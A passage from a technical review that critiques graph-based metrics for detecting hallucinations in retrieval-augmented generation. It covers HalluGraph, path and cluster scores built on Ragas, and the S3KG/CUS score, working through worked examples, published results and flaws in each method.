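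D's score depends on whether "was not born in" counts as compatible with "born in", and the paper doesn't define "compatible". A strict rule would give D 0.70 but reject many faithful paraphrases. A loose rule based on shared words would accept more of them but might give D full marks.

Other metrics handle negation during extraction. *Evaluating Factual Consistency of Texts with Semantic Role Labeling* (2023) replaces triples with seven-slot tuples. One slot is only for negation, so a program can compare the "not" in D separately from the verb. *FactSim* (2026), a metric for summaries of customer reviews, has an LLM rewrite negative phrases, such as changing "not good" to "bad". This suits reviews, but it doesn't work for "not born in", which has no such opposite.

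Scores can also be odd when an answer has no relations. RP would then be zero divided by zero, so Noël and colleagues leave it out. This is reasonable for a single-name answer, but if the small LLM that extracts relations returned none for C, the score would presumably depend on EG alone and rise from 0.85 to 1.

### Tests on legal questions

Noël and colleagues tested HalluGraph on 1,100 synthetic question-answer pairs, half about 25 commercial leases and half about 25 appeal court opinions. For each factual answer they made a false version. Some false versions had a different name in them, such as "Parkview Realty Inc." for "Westfield Properties LLC". Others contained a logical contradiction, such as a calculation that didn't add up. The paper also reports results on two synthetic control sets about coral biology and economics. The baselines included an entailment model and BERTScore, which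 compares texts by the embeddings of their words. The AUCs were:

| Test set | HalluGraph | Entailment model | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| Case law | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| Coral biology | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| Economics | 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.55 |

BERTScore did little better than guessing, which supports the argument that embeddings barely change when a name does. HalluGraph's advantage over the entailment model is less clear. The two scored almost the same on contracts. HalluGraph did much better on case law, but the entailment model may have been at a disadvantage there because it was trained on MNLI, a dataset that consists mostly of single sentences. Laban and colleagues found that a model trained on MNLI had a balanced accuracy of 56.4% when it compared whole documents with whole summaries, and 70.3% when it compared them sentence by sentence. The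 court opinions averaged 650 words, and the HalluGraph paper doesn't mention splitting them.

On the legal questions, EG alone had an AUC of 0.87, RP alone 0.65, and the combined score 0.89. So nearly all of the performance came from checking names, and adding the relations, which are the reason for using an LLM, raised the AUC by 0.02.

This result probably depends heavily on how the test was made. If the false answer names a company that isn't in the lease, EG will catch the error as long as the extractor finds the name. Noël and colleagues don't report separate results for swapped names and for contradictions, so it's unclear how well the method handles errors that introduce no new name. They describe changing "Plaintiff" to "Defendant" as a fatal error that embeddings miss, but EG also misses it whenever both parties appear in the document.

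The errors that LLMs make on their own may be harder to catch. Laban and colleagues tested an entity check on summaries whose errors came from the summarizing models themselves, and it did little better than guessing. They measured balanced accuracy, which isn't directly comparable to AUC, and those models are now old, but the result is still a reason to doubt that a check would reach an AUC of 0.87 on real answers.

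Each question in the test also came from a single lease or opinion, but a RAG system often retrieves several documents. If the context contains two leases, an answer that names the tenant from the wrong lease has an EG of 1. A wrong name is more likely to appear in the context when the system retrieves more text.

Difficult wording lowers the scores of faithful answers. On a subset of contracts with convoluted clauses, the AUC fell to 0.85. Noël and colleagues traced this to the extractor, which sometimes missed entities in complex phrasing or stacked conditions.

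The HalluGraph tests include no LLM judge. A later paper, *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026), compares an entity-level check with LLM-based methods. The check covers names, numbers and other noun phrases. For each one, a program finds the most relevant passage in the context and combines three measures: how well the wording matches, how similar the embeddings are, and how much the numbers overlap. It then repeats the check after small changes, such as removing the best passage, to see whether the context still supports the phrase.

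Jia and colleagues used the entity check to label training data, then trained an LLM on the labels. Averaged over three datasets, with LLaMA2-13B, the trained LLM had an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.77 for Ragas and 0.76 for RefChecker. This result shows that entity checks can produce useful training data, but it doesn't show whether counting entities works better than asking a judge.

An average can stay high even when an answer contains an invented entity. In HalluGraph, an answer with nineteen real names and one invented one has an EG of 0.95. Jia and colleagues avoid this by giving the whole answer the highest risk score among its entities, but a single extraction error can then give a faithful answer a high risk score.

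### Short texts

HalluGraph failed on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that many people answer wrongly because of popular misconceptions. Its AUC was 0.42, so false answers outscored true ones slightly more often than the reverse. The texts averaged 85 words and 6.2 entities, compared with 520 words and 24.1 entities for the contracts, and more than 70% of the cases produced empty or nearly empty graphs. Noël and colleagues conclude that the method needs more than about 400 words and 20 entities. Its AUC was 0.979 on structured control documents above that size.

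TruthfulQA differs from the contracts in length and also in what it tests, which is whether answers are true rather than whether they agree with a retrieved document. The synthetic control tasks give better evidence about the effect of length, and performance on them improved as the context got longer.

However, a long context doesn't help much if the answer is short. If the answer has one entity, EG can only be 0 or 1, and if it has two, only 0, 1/2 or 1, so many answers will tie. Suppose someone asks which party pays for repairs under a 500-word lease. The correct answer is the tenant, but the system replies with just the landlord's name. The name is in the lease, so EG is 1. The answer has no relations, so RP is left out, and the wrong answer gets a perfect score. Many questions put to RAG systems have answers about this short.

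If the extractor finds no entities in an answer, EG is zero divided by zero, and the rule for missing relations doesn't cover that case. This happens with an answer such as "Yes, with 30 days' notice", unless the extractor treats "30 days" as an entity.

### What the guarantee covers

Noël and colleagues describe some answers as "provably grounded". Their proposition is that EG and RP both equal 1 if the answer graph fits inside the combined context and question graph, meaning that each answer entity can be paired with its own source entity in a way that preserves all labels and relations.

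The paper defines these labels as types of entity and relation, and under that definition the proposition is false. Answer E, "Grace Hopper was born in London", is a counterexample. Grace Hopper can be paired with Ada Lovelace, since both are people, and London with London. The relation "born in" is the same in both graphs, so the answer graph matches part of the source graph, but EG is only 1/2. The proposition is true if the labels include the names, but it then adds little to the definitions, because both shares are 1 whenever every part of the answer graph is also in the source graph.

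Even in this corrected form, the guarantee applies to the extracted graphs and not to the texts, so it does not cover claims that the extractor got wrong or missed. In *A Hierarchical Consistency Framework for Auditing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2026), an extractor recovered 34 of 40 selected facts, and four of the six it missed were about history.

### False premises in the question

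EG and RP both accept a match in the question as well as in the context. This is reasonable because an answer often repeats names from the question, and the retrieved passage may not contain them in the same form. But it also means that anything the user assumes in the question counts as established.

Suppose the user asks, "Who was the father of Ada Lovelace, who was born in Paris?" and the system gives answer B: "Ada Lovelace was born in Paris. Her father was Lord Byron." The context gives her birthplace as London, but the question graph contains Paris and the triple (Ada Lovelace, born in, Paris). EG and RP therefore both rise to 1, and the same false answer goes from 0.62 to a perfect score with no change in the context. If a user asks why Ginsburg dissented in *Obergefell*, the question can likewise supply the false relation that RP is meant to detect. Even a neutral question can have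 this effect. If the extractor turns "Was Ada Lovelace born in Paris?" into a triple, a wrong "yes" that repeats the claim gets a perfect score.

LLMs often fail to challenge false premises. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) turned about 13,000 claims into questions and requests at five levels of insistence, from neutral questions to demands for a report supporting the claim. Models that reason step by step before answering failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false claims, and 37% to 70% at the most insistent level. The models date from 2025 and answered without retrieved documents, so current RAG systems may do better.

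*Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) argues that most real questions have true premises and that many benchmarks contain too many false ones. False premises may therefore have little effect on an average score over ordinary questions. They are a more serious problem in law, where a client or a junior lawyer may well misunderstand the rule they are asking about. *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), a study of commercial legal research tools, found that they hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. According to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, the study used more than 200 questions in four categories, one of which was false-premise questions.

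HalluGraph's formula can even score an answer that accepts a false premise higher than one that corrects it. For example, an answer might correct the premise by saying "Ada Lovelace was born in London, not Paris. Her father was Lord Byron." All four entities match the context or the question. But if the extractor produces three triples and labels must match strictly, (Ada Lovelace, not born in, Paris) has no counterpart. RP is then 2/3 and the combined score is 0.90, while the false answer B gets 1.

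A simple change is to count the question's entities but not its relations. B would fall to 0.85 and the correction would stay at 0.90, which at least puts them in the right order. Ignoring the question altogether would widen the gap, since B would score 0.62 and the correction about 0.73, but the correction would lose points for naming the city it rules out.

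## Finding paths and clusters between two linked graphs

Dong and colleagues use a looser test than HalluGraph's exact matching of names. Their program links entities from two texts if the names have similar embeddings, and an entity without a link can still count if it is close to one that has a link. They apply this test to four of the scores in Ragas, each of which compares two texts:

- Factual correctness compares the answer with the reference answer.
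- Faithfulness compares the answer with the context.
- Answer relevancy compares the answer with the question.
- Context relevancy compares the question with the context.

For each pair, the program can calculate a path score, which Dong and colleagues call Multi-Hop Semantic Matching, and a cluster score, which they call Community-Based Semantic Overlap.

The path score is the share of one text's entities, so it depends on which text the program uses. Dong and colleagues specify the text only for context relevancy, where they count the question's entities. For faithfulness, the natural choice is the answer's entities. For factual correctness, counting the answer's entities gives something like precision, and counting the reference answer's gives something like recall. Ragas combines the two by default.

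### Building the merged graph

The program builds one graph from the two texts in four steps.

1. An LLM extracts triples from each text separately.
2. Each triple becomes three nodes, one each for the head, the relation and the tail. An edge runs from the head to the relation and another from the relation to the tail. Each edge costs 0.1, so crossing a whole triple costs 0.2.
3. The program computes the embedding similarity between each entity name in one text and each entity name in the other.
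4. If the embedding similarity of two names is at least 0.7, the program links them with an edge that costs 1 minus the similarity. Identical names are linked at no cost, and the weakest permitted link costs 0.3.

An entity that occurs in several triples of the same text is a single node, which connects those triples. But every relation gets its own numbered node, such as "is_1", even if the same word occurs elsewhere. Otherwise "Lovelace is English" and "Paris is a city" would share the node "is", and the program could find a path from Lovelace to the city.

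The program never compares relation labels between the two texts, so "father of" in the answer has no link to "father of" in the context. It treats "not born in" like any other node between two entities.

### The path score

For each entity in the answer, the program searches for a route to any entity in the context with a total weight of at most 0.5. It uses Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds the lowest-weight routes from a starting point by always extending the lowest-weight route found so far. The path score is the fraction of answer entities that have such a route.

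The table shows the faithfulness scores of the five Lovelace answers. It assumes perfect extraction and that neither "Paris" nor "Grace Hopper" reaches a similarity of 0.7 with any name in the context. The two columns differ in whether the program can follow arrows backwards as well as forwards.

| Answer | Error | One-way edges | Two-way edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | 1 | 1 |
| B | Born in Paris | 2/3 | 1 |
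| C | Father of Lord Byron | 1 | 1 |
| D | Not born in London | 1 | 1 |
| E | Grace Hopper | 1 | 1 |

C and D get full marks because the program checks only whether their entities occur in the context, and all of them do. In E, London matches directly. Grace Hopper has no match, but the program can follow "born in" from her to the answer's London, a distance of 0.2, and then go to the context's London, a distance of 0. She therefore counts as supported even though the context never mentions her.

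B loses a point only if the edges are one-way, because Paris is the tail of its triple and no edge leads away from it. If the program can follow edges backwards, it takes a path of weight 0.2 from Paris through "born in" to Ada Lovelace, who has an exact match in the context.

If A is the only good answer, the AUC is 0.63 for one-way edges and 0.5, the same as guessing, for two-way edges. Counting the entities that have a match would give an AUC of 0.75, because E would then score 1/2.

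The routes can never lower a score. A direct link has a weight of at most 0.3, which is under the limit, so every entity with a match counts even without them. The routes can only add entities that have no match. This is a serious flaw for faithfulness, because the metric should flag entities that have no match in the context.

### How far a route can go

If a route crosses h triples and then takes a link with similarity s, it costs 0.2h + (1 − s). To stay within 0.5, s has to be at least 0.5 + 0.2h:

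| Triples crossed | Similarity needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 (the minimum for a link) |
| 1 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.9 |
| 3 | Impossible |

A path that crosses one triple and then follows the highest-cost link has a total cost of exactly 0.5, so at these settings the cost limit never excludes an entity that is one triple away from a matched entity. A path can cross two triples if it ends in an exact match. For example, an answer might be that Grace Hopper was the niece of a man called Tom, who was born in London. The path to London has a cost of 0.4 from Hopper and 0.2 from Tom, so the score is 1 even though the context contains neither person.

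The limit controls how many triples the program may cross before it takes its first link to the context. Dong and colleagues explain the limit as a way to avoid reaching the context through a chain of weakly similar names. No such chain can form here, because the links run only between the two texts and the first one the program takes already ends in the context.

For the same reason, the relations in the context don't affect the path score. The search stops when it reaches a context entity, so a plain list of the context's entity names would give the same result. Using a list would save some of the work of building the context graph, which is the part of the method that takes the most computation.

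One benefit of allowing routes is that it can make up for failed coreference resolution. Suppose the answer calls Lovelace "the countess" and the extractor fails to link that phrase to her. The triple (the countess, daughter of, Lord Byron) still leads to Byron for 0.2, so "the countess" counts. But Grace Hopper counts in the same way, so the score doesn't distinguish an unmatched alias from a different person.

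Routes can also hide omissions. Suppose an answer gives only Lovelace's birthplace, and the program checks for omissions by counting the reference answer's entities. The answer doesn't mention Lord Byron, but in the reference graph an arrow leads from him through "father of" to Lovelace, whom the answer does mention. All three reference entities therefore count, and the score is 1. Ragas's claim-based F1 would be 0.67.

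### One-way or two-way edges

The score can change greatly depending on whether edges are one-way or two-way. Suppose an answer consists of ten false statements about Lovelace, each ending in a different name that has no match in the context. With one-way edges, only Lovelace counts among the eleven entities, so the score is 1/11, or 0.09. With two-way edges, all ten names are connected back to her, so they count too and the score is 1.

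One-way edges are clearly better here, but they make the score depend on wording. If answer B said "Paris was the birthplace of Ada Lovelace", the extractor would probably return (Paris, birthplace of, Ada Lovelace). An arrow would then lead from Paris to Lovelace, and the score would rise from 2/3 to 1 for the same false claim.

Dong and colleagues describe the edges as directed, which suggests the one-way version. Their pseudocode for the cluster score suggests the opposite, because it divides the graph into clusters and then groups the nodes by cluster. The second step is necessary with the Python package documented in python-louvain's *community API*, which returns a dictionary of each node's cluster and raises an error if the graph is directed. NetworkX's *louvain_communities*, part of the graph library they use, accepts directed graphs and returns clusters that are already grouped.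 The pseudocode is weak evidence, because a program could keep the edge directions for the path score and drop them for the clusters. Anyone who implements the method should test both versions on an answer like B.

### Choosing the similarity threshold

The 0.7 threshold determines which names count as the same. No single threshold is likely to be both low enough to link "Byron" to "Lord Byron" and high enough to keep different people, places and dates apart. "14 March 1879" and "20 March 1879" differ only in the day and probably have a similarity well above 0.7, so the wrong birth date in Ragas' Einstein example would count as a match. As with HalluGraph, a longer context makes false matches more likely.

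Dong and colleagues introduce 0.7 as an example value and use it, with the cost limit of 0.5, for all their results. They leave finding better-founded settings to future work.

A higher threshold would remove some false matches, but it would not help with answer E, because the link between the two Londons is exact. Excluding Grace Hopper would require a cost limit below 0.2. That limit would also apply to direct links, so names would need a similarity above 0.8 to match, and more aliases would fail. Lowering the threshold below 0.5 would not change the path score, because a link with a similarity below 0.5 has a cost above the current limit.

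Raising each edge's weight from 0.1 to 0.3 would be simpler. Crossing one triple would then add 0.6 to a path's total weight, so no path could cross one. The path score would equal the share of answer entities with a similar name in the context. It would still miss the errors in C and D, but E would fall to 1/2 and B would score 2/3 regardless of edge direction.

### The cluster score

The cluster score uses the same merged graph but doesn't search for routes. If two texts are about the same things, their entities should tend to end up in the same clusters, which Dong and colleagues call communities and find with the Louvain algorithm.

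Louvain tries to divide a graph so that most of the connections are inside clusters and few run between them. It measures this by modularity. If m is the total weight of all edges, L the weight of the edges inside a cluster, and d the sum of the weights of the edges at each of its nodes, then the modularity of a division is the sum, over all clusters, of

L/m − (d/2m)²

The first term is the share of the edge weight that lies inside the cluster. The second is the share expected there if the edges were placed at random while each node kept its total weight. This calculation gives edges within a triple a weight of 0.9 and each link between the texts a weight equal to its similarity. It does not use the costs from the path score.

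As NetworkX describes it, the algorithm starts with each node in its own cluster. It then moves each node to the cluster that increases modularity most, if any move increases it. When no more moves help, it treats each cluster as a single node and repeats the process, stopping when it can't improve the result further. It doesn't always find the best division, and because it visits the nodes in random order, two runs can give different results.

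This matters for short answers. The merged graph for answer E has only eight nodes. If the edges are two-way, these two divisions are almost equally good:

- In the first, Grace Hopper and the answer's London are in one cluster, the context's London is in another, and Ada Lovelace and Lord Byron are in a third. Its modularity is 0.367. No cluster contains entities from both texts, so E scores 0.
- In the second, Grace Hopper and both Londons share a cluster, and Ada Lovelace and Lord Byron are in the other. Its modularity is 0.359. Both of the answer's entities are now in a cluster with a context entity, so the share of answer entities that count is 1.

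The first division is slightly better, but Louvain can get stuck at the second because moving any single node makes that division worse. A false answer can therefore score 0 or 1 depending on where the algorithm stops. Fixing the random seed would make the score repeatable but no less arbitrary.

The cluster score also ignores what the relations mean. With two-way edges, the merged graph for C, in which Lovelace is the father, has the same shape and weights as the one for A. The graphs differ only in their arrows and labels, which the algorithm then doesn't use, so any difference between the scores of A and C would come from chance.

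### Two versions of the cluster score

Dong and colleagues define the cluster score in two inconsistent ways. Their formula gives the share of the answer's entities that are in a cluster with at least one context entity, while their pseudocode gives the share of clusters that contain entities from both the answer and the context.

Suppose an answer has four entities and Louvain finds three clusters. The first contains three answer entities and some context entities, the second contains only the fourth answer entity, and the third contains only context entities. The score is 3/4 = 0.75 by the formula but 1/3 ≈ 0.33 by the pseudocode.

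The formula and the pseudocode can differ much more when the context is long. If all of a faithful answer's entities fall into one mixed cluster and the rest of the context forms nine other clusters, the formula gives 1 and the pseudocode gives 0.1. The pseudocode thus lowers the score of a faithful answer for leaving out most of the context, as does one of the baselines in the HalluGraph paper.

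Dong and colleagues don't state which version produced their results, so a low cluster score in the experiments is hard to interpret. It could come from a bad answer or just from a large number of clusters.

### Comparison with Ragas and with people

Dong and colleagues tested the method on questions from the test set of UDA-QA, which contains English questions based on Wikipedia, and from MS MARCO, which contains real questions asked on Bing with answers written by people. They built an ordinary RAG system that split the source pages into passages, retrieved those most similar to the question and had GPT-4o-mini write the answer. They then compared the graph scores with those from Ragas 0.3.3.

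GPT-4o-mini also extracted the triples, and the embedding model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 both retrieved the passages and linked the entities. Reusing the models is convenient but not ideal for a test. If the embedding model gives two different companies nearly the same embedding, the retriever may fetch a passage about the wrong one, and the metric may miss the error for the same reason.

Two annotators with a background in language processing rated a random 10% of the data on the same four qualities. Neither the number of rated answers nor the agreement between the annotators appears in the paper, so it is hard to judge how much weight these ratings can bear. The results in outline were:

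| Quality | Path score and Ragas | Cluster score and Ragas | Graph scores and annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual correctness | High correlation | Weaker | Moderate to high |
| Answer relevancy | High correlation | Weaker | Moderate to high |
| Faithfulness | Little correlation | Moderate | Moderate to high |
| Context relevancy | Relatively low | Relatively low | Weaker than the rest |

The high correlation for answer relevancy makes sense because routes are useful for measuring it. A good answer has to contain something that isn't in the question. If someone asks who Ada Lovelace's father was, the question doesn't mention Lord Byron, but the answer's triple connects him to Lovelace, who is in the question. Being one step away from the topic is a reasonable sign of relevance. The score can also agree with Ragas here without detecting falsehoods, since Ragas' *answer relevance* doesn't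 depend on factual accuracy either.

When measuring faithfulness, by contrast, a new name one step from a known one may well be invented. This probably helps explain why the path score correlated so little with Ragas. Another likely reason is that an LLM working from retrieved passages mostly uses names from those passages. If nearly every answer has a path score close to 1, the scores vary too little to correlate strongly with Ragas.

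The path score has a low correlation with Ragas on faithfulness but a moderate to high correlation with the annotators. Both results are possible even if Ragas also agrees closely with the annotators. For example, if the path score had a correlation of 0 with Ragas and 0.6 with the annotators on the same answers, Ragas could still have a correlation of up to 0.8 with the annotators. Dong and colleagues cover only the graph scores when they discuss the annotated data, so they don't show which method agreed better with the annotators on faithfulness.

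They conclude that the two graph scores complement each other, with the path score better for closely related entities and the cluster score better for complex relationships. The correlations alone don't establish this. Testing it would require grouping the answers by how complex their relationships are and comparing the scores within each group.

### Why context relevancy came out worst

Dong and colleagues attribute the weak result on context relevancy to retrieved passages covering many things besides the question. This makes a passage's graph scattered, so it shares fewer clusters with the question and gets a lower score.

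This fits the pseudocode for the cluster score, where every extra cluster in the context lowers the result, but not the pseudocode for the path score. The path score divides by the number of entities in the question, so extra names in the context can only add matches. Lower scores alone would not explain a weak correlation either, since subtracting the same amount from every score leaves the correlation unchanged.

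A more likely explanation is that a passage can name everything in the question without answering it. If someone asks who Lovelace's father was, a passage about her work on computing may get a path score of 1 because it names her, but an LLM judge should rate it irrelevant or only partly relevant.

The scores are also coarse, since most questions contain only a few entities. If the extractor finds no triples in the question, the program returns 0 however good the passage is. The Ragas score is coarse too. In the version described in Ragas' *nvidia metrics*, an LLM rates the context twice, each time as 0, 1 or 2, and the program rescales and averages the ratings, so the result can only be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. Because both scores are coarse, their correlation can be low even if they generally agree.

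### Replacing the answers with right and wrong ones

In another experiment, Dong and colleagues replaced the generated answers with the reference answers or deliberately incorrect ones. The path score was consistently close to 1 for the reference answers and close to 0 for the incorrect ones. Ragas generally scored the reference answers higher, but separated the two groups less sharply. The cluster score did badly on the reference answers and well on the incorrect ones.

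This is the best result for the path score, but its value depends on how the researchers made the incorrect answers, which they don't explain. An answer gets a path score near 0 only if almost none of its entities has a match in the other text or is one triple away from an entity that does. None of answers B to E meets this condition when compared with the context. The incorrect answers must therefore have been about something else entirely, such as a fact about volcanoes in reply to the Lovelace question.

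The program also returns 0 whenever either text yields no entities, and entities come only from triples. If the incorrect answers were phrases such as "I don't know", the extractor would find no triples and the score would be 0 regardless of what the question was about. The same rule can give a score of 0 to a correct answer, such as "London" for a question about Lovelace's birthplace, because a single name is not a triple.

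The high scores for reference answers also need careful interpretation. To measure factual correctness, the program compares the answer with the reference answer. When the reference answer replaces the original answer, the program would be comparing a text with itself, so any sensible metric should give a score close to 1. Dong and colleagues explain the experiment using the comparison between the reference answer and the question, which is more informative. But this comparison tests whether an answer is on topic, and a false answer can be on topic too.

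Dong and colleagues tested extreme cases, in which the answers were totally wrong or totally correct, as they say in their introduction. Their abstract less accurately presents the experiment as evidence that the method is more sensitive than Ragas to subtle differences in meaning. Among the Lovelace answers, the subtle errors are the reversal in C and the "not" in D, and both answers get full marks on the path score.

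A wide gap between good and bad scores does not prove that a metric is accurate. Suppose one metric gives every good answer 0.7 and every bad one 0.4, while another gives them 0.99 and 0.01. Both have an AUC of 1. The wider gap makes it easier to choose a cut-off, but reporting an AUC for each method would have allowed a better comparison.

The cluster score's poor result on reference answers is easier to understand if the program followed the pseudocode. A score of 1 would then require every cluster to contain entities from both texts, so one extra topic in the reference answer would prevent it.

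### Cost, and the proposal to match whole triples

For Dong and colleagues, the main limitation is that the graphs take longer to build as the context grows, which makes the method hard to use on a large scale. Most of this time probably goes into extraction, because an LLM has to read the whole context and write out its triples. Comparing 10 answer entities with 500 context entities takes only 5,000 similarity calculations, which a computer does almost instantly. A developer who tests many answers against the same documents could build the context graphs once and store them.

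The other limitation they mention is that the method compares only individual entities. They propose extending the comparison to whole triples but don't describe how. They also suggest testing "negative rejection", an LLM's ability to decline to answer when the context lacks the information. The current path score would probably give such a refusal 0, because a refusal contains no triples.

Matching whole triples could catch C, but only if the program compares them part by part. If it turned each triple into a sentence and compared the embeddings, "Ada Lovelace was the father of Lord Byron" would be very close to "Lord Byron was the father of Ada Lovelace". In the tennis example by Arumugam and colleagues, the similarity after such a reversal was still far above the threshold of 0.7. Comparing head with head and tail with tail would show that C has the two people in the wrong places. It would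 also show that E has the wrong person, since Grace Hopper would have to match Ada Lovelace and could no longer count as matched through London. Answer D would still need a separate rule for negation.

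## Comparing the answer's graph with the reference answer and the context

The path and cluster scores ignore what relations mean, so reversing a relation doesn't lower an answer's score. Arumugam and colleagues try to fix this by comparing whole graphs, including relation labels and arrow directions. Their metric, S3KG (Semantic Structural Similarity for Knowledge Graphs), measures how similar two graphs are as a single number. Half of that number comes from the graphs' structure and half from embeddings of their triples.

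### Matching triples and merging labels

An LLM receives the reference answer, the generated answer and the context in one prompt and extracts a list of triples from each. The prompt requires the same label wherever the same entity or relation occurs. This makes the graphs easier to match, but the LLM sees the correct answer while it extracts triples from the generated answer, so its triples may hide a difference that the metric should detect.

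The program then prepares each pair of graphs in two steps.

1. It writes every triple as a short sentence and computes an embedding for it with Sentence-BERT, a widely used embedding model. For each triple in the first graph, it picks the most similar triple in the second. There is no minimum similarity, so even an invented claim gets a partner.
2. It looks up the most similar entity label in the second graph for each entity label in the first. If the similarity is above 0.65, the two labels become one. Relation labels go through the same process separately.

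Merging lets "found" match "discovered", but it can also merge labels that mean different things. Arumugam and colleagues give "daughter of" and "mother of" as a pair that the method can't handle. Suppose the reference graph contains (Ada Lovelace, daughter of, Lord Byron) and the answer graph contains (Ada Lovelace, father of, Lord Byron). If the similarity of the two relations is above 0.65, the graphs become identical and the comparison misses the error. The correct triple (Lord Byron, father of, Ada Lovelace) would lose points because its arrow points the other way.

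### One round of the Weisfeiler-Lehman kernel

A graph kernel is a function that takes two graphs and returns a similarity, typically by counting the features they share. S3KG uses a kernel from Shervashidze, Schweitzer and colleagues (2011), in *Weisfeiler-Lehman Graph Kernels*, who based it on a test of whether two graphs have the same structure and designed it for large graphs. It starts with the label of each node. In every round, each node gets a new label made up of its old one, the relations that connect it to its neighbours, and the neighbours' labels. K(G₁, G₂) is then a sum over all the labels from all rounds, in which each label contributes its count in the first graph times its count in the second. The structural score is

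S_WL = K(G₁, G₂) / √(K(G₁, G₁) × K(G₂, G₂))

so two identical graphs score 1.

In answer C, Lovelace is the father of Byron. The graph of this answer and the reference graph for the Lovelace question start with the same three labels: Ada Lovelace, London and Lord Byron. The table shows the labels after one round, if each node collects only what its outgoing arrows lead to.

| Node | Reference graph | Answer C | Same label? |
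|---|---|---|---|
| London | no outgoing arrows | no outgoing arrows | Yes |
| Ada Lovelace | born in London | born in London; father of Lord Byron | No |
| Lord Byron | father of Ada Lovelace | no outgoing arrows | No |

The graphs share three labels at the start and one after the first round, so K(G₁, G₂) = 4. Each graph shares all six labels with itself, so the score is 4/6, or 0.67.

S3KG runs five rounds, so mismatches lower the score more. Once a node's label differs between the graphs, it differs in every later round, and so does the label of any node with an arrow to it. After five rounds C scores 8/18, or 0.44. Answer B, which moves Lovelace's birth to Paris, falls from 0.50 after one round to 3/18, or 0.17, if the program doesn't merge "Paris" with "London". The penalty depends on where an error is in the graph, not on how serious it is. B and C each contain one true and one false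 claim, and B scores lower only because its error removes London from the graph, while in C London still matches in every round.

In principle, the kernel can catch errors that triple-by-triple matching can't. In the earlier example, Anna sells a house to Ben and a car to Carl. If each sale is a separate node labelled "sale", swapping the buyers leaves the list of triples unchanged. But after one round, each sale's label combines its item with its buyer, so the kernel can detect the swap. S3KG wouldn't benefit as it stands, because its extractor returns only labels, so the two "sale" nodes would merge into one.

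### The embedding half and the reversed tennis result

For the other half of the score, the program averages the embeddings of all the triples in the first graph, averages those of the triples it picked from the second, and takes the cosine between the two averages (negative values count as 0). The final score is

S3KG = (1 − α) × S_WL + α × S_SBERT

where S_SBERT is that cosine. The default α is 0.5, an equal blend.

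The main demonstration is a pair of tennis sentences in which the winner and the loser trade places. S3KG gives the pair 0.48, while seven other measures give it between 0.69 and 1.00. *Evaluation of Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models* (Arumugam, Nallaretnam and colleagues, 2026), a shorter version of the work, lists the two halves of the score as 0.831 and 0.136 and labels 0.831 as the structural half. These labels are probably swapped. A reversal barely changes an embedding, which fits the higher number. In the kernel, the two names match at the start and nothing matches afterwards, which gives 2/12, or 0.17, after five rounds, much closer to 0.136.

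The longer paper counts a score above 0.5 as "similar". By that cut-off, S3KG classifies the reversed pair correctly by a margin of 0.02, and the other seven measures get it wrong. Using one cut-off is unfair because the measures have different scales. ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap, scores the reversed pair 0.69 and a pair of sentences with the same meaning 0.85, so a cut-off of 0.77 would classify both correctly. The gap between the two scores is better evidence. S3KG scores the pairs 0.48 and 1.00, while BERTScore gives both 0.98, and BLEU, another word-overlap measure, scores the reversed pair higher than the pair with the same meaning.

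### GoldSim, CtxSim and their harmonic mean

Arumugam and colleagues apply S3KG twice to each answer:

- GoldSim compares the answer graph with the reference graph and measures correctness.
- CtxSim compares the answer graph with the context graph and measures faithfulness.

They combine the two in a harmonic mean, the Contextual Understanding Score:

CUS = 2 × GoldSim × CtxSim / (GoldSim + CtxSim)

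As with F1, one low score pulls the result down more than it would in an ordinary average.

They scored four open models with about 7 billion parameters on 400 questions from each of two datasets, PubMedQA (biomedical research) and MesaQA (consumer health). On PubMedQA, Mistral-7B had an average GoldSim of 0.514, an average CtxSim of 0.733 and a CUS of 0.592. The harmonic mean of the two averages is 0.604, but the reported CUS is lower because the program computes a CUS for each question and then averages them. If one answer has a GoldSim of 0.8 and a CtxSim of 0.4, and another has the reverse, both averages are 0.6 and so is their harmonic mean, but each answer has a CUS of 0.53. The average of the per-question values can never exceed the harmonic mean of the averages, and the two are equal only if the ratio of GoldSim to CtxSim is the same for every question.

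The combined score, CUS, doesn't separate correctness from faithfulness. Mistral-7B had the highest CUS on both datasets, but Gemma-7B had the highest GoldSim on both, so a developer who cares most about correct answers would choose Gemma. On MesaQA, Mistral's lead in CUS was only 0.678 to 0.677.

CtxSim was higher than GoldSim for every model on both datasets. Arumugam and colleagues conclude that the models elaborate on the context instead of writing concise answers like the reference. That may be true, but the matching step also favours longer texts, because the program picks the closest match for each answer triple, and a context with fifty triples offers more candidates than a reference answer with five. Some of the difference would probably remain even if the answers closely followed the reference.

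The scores are also hard to interpret on their own. A GoldSim of 0.514 doesn't mean half the claims are correct, and nobody compared GoldSim or CtxSim with human ratings of the answers.

### Answers that leave something out

Suppose an answer gives only Lovelace's birthplace, while the reference also names her father. In GoldSim the answer is the first graph, so the program looks for a match in the reference for each of the answer's triples. It picks the birthplace triple and ignores the one about her father. The embedding half of the score is then 1, as if the answer were complete.

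The two papers don't make clear whether the kernel uses the whole reference graph or only the picked triples. If it uses the whole graph, the half-answer gets a structural score of 0.82 and a blended score of 0.91. If it uses only the picked triples, both scores are 1. Ragas's recall for the same answer would be 0.5.

GoldSim matches graphs in one direction, testing how well the second graph covers the first. Its definition puts the answer first and the reference second, so the score behaves more like precision. Arumugam and colleagues write that matching in one direction emphasizes recall, which would be right if the reference came first. They leave matching in both directions to future work.

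Reversing the order would only partly solve the problem. The program would average the embeddings of both reference triples and compare the result with the answer's single triple. If the two reference triples have a similarity of c, the cosine would be √((1 + c)/2). With c = 0.5, an answer that omits half the facts would still get 0.87 on the embedding half of the score.

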